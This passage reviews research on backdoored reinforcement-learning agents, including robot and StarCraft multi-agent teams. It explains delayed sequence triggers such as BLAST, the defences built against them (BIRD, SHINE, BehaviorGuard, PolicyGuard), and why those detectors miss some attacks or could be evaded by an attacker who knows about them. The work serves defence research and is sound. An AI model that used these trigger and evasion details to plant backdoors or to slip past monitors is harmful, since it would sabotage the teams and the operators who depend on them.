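The attack leaves the reward function unchanged, but the attacker needs control over how the network learns, because training includes an extra step that pushes the policy towards the target behaviour whenever the patch is present. That is close to the access that the cooperative attacks assume, and more than the paper describes, which is an attacker who can only insert visual triggers into a small share of the training data. The paper also doesn't state how many trials the percentages are based on.

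Rathbun and colleagues transferred Daze to two physical robots, a TurtleBot2 and a Fetch. When the trigger was in view, the TurtleBot2 accelerated and crashed at an intersection. The Fetch, which was carrying a ball to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The paper gives success rates only for the simulated versions of these tasks.

In the TurtleBot3 study and each of the Daze demonstrations, the backdoored robot was not part of a team. Li and colleagues tested an attack on a team of ten physical robots, but it used a hostile robot and no backdoor. It is therefore still untested whether a backdoor in one physical robot could make a whole team fail.

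There also appears to be no public report of a backdoored reinforcement learning agent outside research. The precedents that Vyas and colleagues cite come from the wider software industry. A malicious package called torchtriton reached developers because their installation tools chose it over the genuine package of the same name. A backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils could have let an attacker run code on other people's computers. A flaw in the model-sharing site Hugging Face let attackers take over the old names of renamed projects. These incidents make it plausible that someone could distribute a tampered component like TrojanentRL's, but none involved a backdoor in a trained policy.

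## 2022 to 2026: Detecting and removing the hidden behaviour

A user who receives a trained team usually does not know what the trigger is, and a backdoored team does well in ordinary tests. Defences therefore rely on indirect signs, such as observations that never occur in normal play or a sudden fall in reward. Researchers developed most of these defences for single agents or two-player games. Among the reinforcement-learning defences described here, published results on cooperative teams exist only for BIRD, SHINE and BehaviorGuard, and most of those results concern MARNet, the attack that puts a backdoor in every agent.

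### Retraining on the normal task

The simplest remedy is *fine-tuning*, or training the agent a little longer on its normal task in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. In the original MARNet experiments, fine-tuning did not fully remove the backdoor. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used MARNet to backdoor five QMIX teams and five COMA teams, then fine-tuned them in games without the trigger. With the trigger present, the average winning rate rose only from 6.5% to 6.7% for QMIX and from 1.3% to 5.3% for COMA. As in the two-player attack *BACKDOORL*, the agents probably kept the backdoor because fine-tuning never activated it.

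Retraining works much better if the trigger appears while the agents earn their true rewards. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) retrained MARNet teams this way. Their win rate in games with the trigger rose from 19.6% to 82.6% for QMIX and from 62.0% to 88.9% for COMA. But a user who doesn't know the trigger can retrain this way only if the attacker keeps performing the trigger during retraining.

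Winning rates before any defence also differ widely between the two papers. The same attack left COMA teams winning 1.3% of games in one and 62.0% in the other. Chen, Guo and colleagues added the trigger at every step, while Yuan and colleagues added it at each step with some probability, which probably explains part of the gap. A defence's final winning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended rate from the same experiment.

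### Filtering what the agent observes

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and cleans its observations. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, record a small number of clean interactions and work out which directions the observations normally vary in. These directions span the *safe subspace*. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) writes the projection onto it as

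Proj_E = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ

Here u₁ to u_d are the d main directions of variation, each of length 1. Multiplying an observation by this matrix keeps the part that lies along those directions and deletes the rest.

Suppose an observation has two numbers, and the second is always 0 in clean play. The safe subspace is the line where the second number is 0. If a trigger changes (0.6, 0) to (0.6, 1), the projection changes it back to (0.6, 0) before the agent receives it, so the backdoor isn't activated.

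The guarantee assumes that the whole trigger lies outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which protects agents that control mobile phone networks, still makes this assumption. When it holds, the defence needs very little data. Recovery stayed at 100% when the number of clean states fell from 2,048 to 8.

BLAST's trigger does not fit the assumption, because an enemy marine can take each of its positions during an ordinary battle. The projection should therefore leave most of the trigger intact. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used triggers that blend in with normal observations to demonstrate a similar weakness in the Atari game Breakout. They proposed monitoring the network's internal activity instead.

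Filtering can also damage normal play, although the size of the loss varied between experiments. In Breakout, Chen, Guo and colleagues found that it cut a backdoored agent's normal score from 298 to 142. When Chen, Chin and colleagues later tested filtering as part of their work on their own defence, Plan2Cleanse, the score fell only from 22.9 to 21.5, measured on a different scale. The loss may depend on how well the recorded interactions cover the game.

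### Searching for moves that make the agent lose

If the trigger is something another player does, a defender can look for it by playing against the suspect agent. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) relies on a noticeable drop in a backdoored agent's accumulated reward several steps after the trigger. It trains a probing opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's. The defender reverses the reward for much the same reason as the attacker, to find harmful behaviour without specifying it in advance. If the opponent finds moves that make the agent's performance collapse, PolicyCleanse retrains the agent to resist them.

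Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with a tree search. In a simulator, it tries many sequences of opponent moves and concentrates on the branches that have hurt the suspect agent most. It only needs to query the agent, without reading or changing its network.

Chen, Chin and colleagues compared the methods on agents backdoored with *BACKDOORL*, allowing each search up to 1,000 episodes. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, Plan2Cleanse found a working trigger in 99.7% of searches, PolicyCleanse in 60.9% and random moves in 3.0%. In the ant version, Plan2Cleanse succeeded in 94.6% of searches, while PolicyCleanse succeeded about as often as random moves (59.5% and 58.6%). Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

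Once it has found a trigger, Plan2Cleanse can also protect the agent during play. Whenever the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger move, Plan2Cleanse simulates several alternatives for the agent and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. In the humanoid contest, each decision takes about 2,000 simulated steps. The agent's win rate against the trigger rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than a clean agent's 47.0%. In the ant contest, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

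Nobody has tested either method on a cooperative team, but BLAST's trigger on the StarCraft map 8m suggests that the starting position would be harder to find than the moves. The trigger consists of four enemy moves, so if the enemy marine has six options at each step, there are only 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences to try from a given position. But the starting position must lie within a very narrow range relative to one particular agent, and the user doesn't know which of the eight agents that is.

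A guard that runs during play and reacts only to suspicious enemy moves would be inactive for most of a BLAST attack, because the enemy has returned to ordinary play by the time the backdoored agent misbehaves. The guard might still stop the attack before it starts, since making the agent move differently for one step could break the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

BIRD tries to recover the trigger from the network. It needs the agent's value network as well as its policy, because an attacker who rewards misbehaviour also teaches the value network to overrate situations that contain the trigger. BIRD searches for a small, compact change to the observation that raises the predicted value as much as possible. It then adds this pattern to every observation and replays the game. A clean agent should play about as well as before or better, while a backdoored one should collapse. BIRD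 reports a backdoor if

(average reward with the pattern − average reward without it) / largest possible difference ≤ −0.9

The reconstructed pattern seldom matches the real trigger exactly, so retraining the agent to ignore the pattern may leave the real trigger working. BIRD therefore resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the pattern, on the theory that the real trigger uses many of the same neurons. It then retrains the agent on the true rewards with the pattern present, while limiting how much the agent's behaviour can change in situations without a trigger.

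This worked well against MARNet. With the trigger present, the QMIX teams' win rate rose from 6.5% to 70.9%, close to their 74.4% without the trigger. For COMA it rose from 1.3% to 90.7%, but it reached only 6.7% when Chen, Guo and colleagues left out the neuron reset. Their detector also correctly classified all ten COMA teams, five backdoored and five clean.

SHINE starts from games the agent has lost. One model estimates which steps contributed most to the defeats. A second procedure hides as much of the observation at those steps as it can without changing the agent's action, and the part left visible is probably the trigger. SHINE then retrains the agent in the environment where the attacks occurred. It uses the reconstructed trigger to tell clean states from poisoned ones so that it can preserve the agent's normal behaviour.

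SHINE raised the win rate of MARNet's QMIX teams in triggered games from 19.6% to 99.1%, and that of its COMA teams from 62.0% to 92.3%. It needs no clean environment and can find the trigger from 20 lost games. But it works only after an attack has happened, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge could be damaging in critical applications. Its search for important steps could also go wrong against BLAST, because the decisive mistakes happen after the enemy has finished the trigger. Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce the Atari results, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author.

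### Three detectors that struggled with BLAST

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against three detectors. Two of them, *activation clustering* and *spectral signatures*, come from research on image classifiers and look for the effects of poisoned samples inside the network. The researchers collected 28,000 clean and 950 poisoned samples from a VDN team on 8m and sorted them by the agent's action.

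Activation clustering compresses the activity of the network's second-to-last layer to three numbers per sample and divides the samples into two groups. If the backdoor leaves a trace, the poisoned samples should end up together, but they did not. Spectral signatures give each sample an outlier score based on how far its activity lies from the average in the direction of greatest variation. The poisoned samples scored about the same as the clean ones.

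The clustering test was hard because only 3.3% of the samples were poisoned, and a method that always makes two groups may split the clean samples in half. Fang and colleagues don't specify whether the poisoned samples come from the five trigger steps, the attack period or both. There may be little to detect at the start of the trigger, since the network has observed only an enemy at a normal distance.

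The third detector, BIRD, found the backdoor in only two of nine models, the VDN team on 3m and the MAPPO team on 2s3z. Fang and colleagues attribute all three detectors' failures to BLAST's delay. In most earlier attacks, the agent misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. BLAST's agent misbehaves only after the trigger is complete, so its reward looks normal while the reconstructed trigger is present.

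The delay probably matters, but it may not be the main reason that BIRD failed. The original BIRD compares the rewards of whole games, so harm that comes a few steps later would still count. Fang and colleagues instead set the threshold at the largest drop between consecutive rewards in normal play, plus the standard deviation. In SMAC, the reward jumps when an enemy dies and falls back a step later, so ordinary battles already contain large drops, which make the threshold high.

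BIRD's original rule might not have worked either, because SMAC gives points for damage even in a defeat. BLAST's real trigger lowers the VDN team's reward on 8m from 19.23 to 10.05 out of 20, a change of −0.46. The largest change in any of the nine models is −0.85, which still misses the limit of −0.9. Even a perfect reconstruction that caused the same damage would therefore go unreported. Applied to winning rates, the rule would catch at least four of the nine. (BIRD adds its pattern at every step, which could do more harm than the single attack period behind these figures.)

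BIRD is also poorly suited to the shape of BLAST's trigger, which is a series of positions, because it looks for a compact patch. Its detector had already done worse against *BACKDOORL*, whose trigger is a sequence of actions. In one competitive game, its F1 score, which falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms, was 0.667, compared with a perfect 1.0 against MARNet on COMA.

Fang and colleagues write that all existing defences assume immediate harm. This claim is too broad, because PolicyCleanse assumes that reward falls several steps after the trigger. They did not test PolicyCleanse or SHINE.

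### BehaviorGuard: measuring unusual actions

BehaviorGuard looks at the agent's actions instead of the trigger or the reward. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor always shifts the agent's action probabilities, whatever the trigger looks like. The defender first records clean play and calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. At every step t, the *drift score* measures how far the current probabilities pₜ,ₖ are from those averages:

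BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a marine's averages are 0.6 for attacking, 0.3 for moving and 0.1 for stopping, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Ignoring ε, a step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a drift score of 0.25. If the marine starts to walk away, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 6.25.

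A backdoor may affect only a few steps, which would hardly change the average score. BehaviorGuard therefore also calculates a *tail statistic*, the share of steps with a rare drift score. It fits a smooth curve to the observed scores to estimate how common each value is, and counts a score as rare if its estimated density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in clean play, so about 5% of clean steps count as rare.

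Next, BehaviorGuard converts the average drift and the tail statistic to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each lies above its average in clean runs. The overall score is

(z_drift + z_tail) / √2

BehaviorGuard reports a possible backdoor if the overall score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. For example, z-scores of 2.5 and 1.8 give an overall score of 3.0. If clean scores followed a standard normal distribution, the threshold would be about 1.6, so BehaviorGuard would report a possible backdoor.

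#### Correcting the actions

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during play, without retraining the agent. It stores a *reference action* for each time step, which is the most common action at that step in clean play. If the drift score stays above the 95th percentile of clean steps for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action with the reference action half the time until the score drops.

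In a cooperative team, BehaviorGuard calculates a drift score for each agent and combines the scores. When it switches on, it can replace the actions of every agent, including clean ones.

This correction is crude because the reference action depends only on the time step. A marine might be told to shoot because marines usually shoot at step 14, even if no enemy is in range. The guard also could not act before the fifth step of a 20-step attack, and it would replace about 8 of the backdoored agent's 20 actions. Those occasional corrections may still be enough if they keep the agent close to its team.

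### Results on MARNet and a BLAST-like attack

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard and several other defences against MARNet. Each figure is an average winning rate over 1,000 games:

| Defence | QMIX, no trigger | QMIX, trigger | COMA, no trigger | COMA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 35.7% |
| Retraining | 98.6% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 93.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
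| SHINE | 98.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

SHINE worked best for QMIX and BehaviorGuard for COMA, though BehaviorGuard's lead over BIRD was well within the reported variation. BehaviorGuard had the advantage of doing well with both algorithms while hardly affecting normal play, whereas BIRD lowered the QMIX team's performance by more than five percentage points when the trigger was absent. BehaviorGuard was also much quicker. On Atari games, its whole procedure, including 1,000 episodes of play, took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

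Some of the comparison figures may not be new measurements. For QMIX with the trigger, the average win rate is 82.6% after retraining, and 33.2% and 85.3% with two defences adapted from image classifiers. *SHINE* reports the same three averages, although its undefended team won 19.6% of games instead of 21.9%. Three matches are unlikely in independent experiments, but the margins of error and the COMA results differ between the papers.

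To compare different attacks, the researchers calculate a *mitigation rate*, the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

(result with defence − result without defence) / (clean result − result without defence)

For QMIX, BehaviorGuard's rate is (96.9 − 21.9) / (99.1 − 21.9) = 0.97. They used this measure for a cooperative attack with a trigger like BLAST's:

| Defence | Mitigation rate on the BLAST-like attack |
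|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.817 ± 0.12 |
| SHINE | 0.840 ± 0.06 |
| BehaviorGuard | 0.953 ± 0.05 |

If the attack had been as damaging as BLAST was to the VDN team on 8m, these rates would mean winning about 79%, 81% and 91% of triggered battles. BehaviorGuard's lead over BIRD is uncertain because the margins overlap.

BIRD therefore looks fairly strong here, although it had detected only two of Fang and colleagues' nine BLAST models. Fang and colleagues tested whether BIRD could recognise a backdoored model, whereas the mitigation rate measures how well a model already known to be backdoored plays after BIRD has repaired it. The repair can succeed with an imperfect reconstruction because BIRD resets neurons and retrains the agent. A user who relied on BIRD's detector would have left seven of the nine models unrepaired.

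The attacks also differed. Yu and colleagues describe theirs only as "similar to" BLAST, with triggers made of sequences of agents' actions. They don't report the map, the learning algorithm, how many agents carried the backdoor or whether the harm was delayed, each of which could affect how well a defence works.

BLAST and BehaviorGuard come from the same research group and share three authors, Xueyu Yin, Yinbo Yu and Chunwei Tian. Since the group knew the attack well, it is surprising that they tested BehaviorGuard against an imitation of BLAST instead of BLAST itself. No independent team appears to have tested BehaviorGuard against BLAST.

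### How general is the drift signal?

A backdoor does not always change an agent's action probabilities when the trigger is absent, although Yu and colleagues say it inevitably does. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tested "hard-coded" backdoors, in which a simple condition switches the agent from a normal policy to a failing one. Until the trigger appears, such an agent acts exactly like the normal policy, so there is no drift to detect. A trained network may well show some drift because it has to learn both behaviours, but this is not guaranteed.

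Even during an attack, the drift score can miss harmful actions because it ignores the situation. Suppose a well-trained marine's policy always puts all its probability on one action, and in clean play the marine attacks on 60% of steps and moves on 40%. The drift score is then 0.67 for every attack and 1.5 for every move, whether the marine is taking up a better position or leaving the fight. BLAST's agent mostly moves, so only an unusually long run of moves would reveal the backdoor. The guard would never switch on, because it responds only when individual scores exceed the 95th percentile.

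The paper also doesn't specify how the team version combines the agents' scores. If it averages them, one backdoored agent among eight contributes only an eighth of its drift to the team's score. MARNet affects every agent that sees its trigger, so BehaviorGuard's success against MARNet is little evidence that it would work against an attack through a single agent.

BehaviorGuard also needs records of clean behaviour, and it is unclear where a user would get them. Yu and colleagues assume that the user has received a finished policy and cannot retrain it. Such a user probably doesn't have a separate clean policy to record. If the records come from the suspect policy in games without the trigger, any drift in those games becomes part of the baseline, and BehaviorGuard can only detect further changes once an attack begins. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy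 may also require new records.

The threshold is set so that about 5% of clean runs exceed it and cause false alarms. If a user checked each of the usual 32 SMAC test battles separately, a clean team would set off 1.6 alarms on average, with an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of at least one. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence, and the user would have to check whether alarms occur much more often than expected.

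The most important missing test is one against an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could penalise drift during training, or choose harmful behaviour that uses ordinary actions at their usual frequencies. Yu and colleagues leave this test to future work.

PolicyGuard learns from 20,000 episodes of normal play, then scores how unfamiliar the agent's latest observation and action are at each step. In two-player games, it gave a backdoored step a higher score than a clean one about 86% of the time. Guo and Huang also tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence and chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the score low. At the usual poisoning rate of 20%, the agent did not learn the backdoor. Above 40%, the attack began to work, but the agent's normal play got worse and its behaviour became conspicuous again.

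An attacker who wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept a weaker attack. But Guo and Huang tested this in only two contests, each with a single victim. A backdoored agent in a team may not need to behave as unusually, because its teammates' responses to a small change in its behaviour can cause the team to lose.
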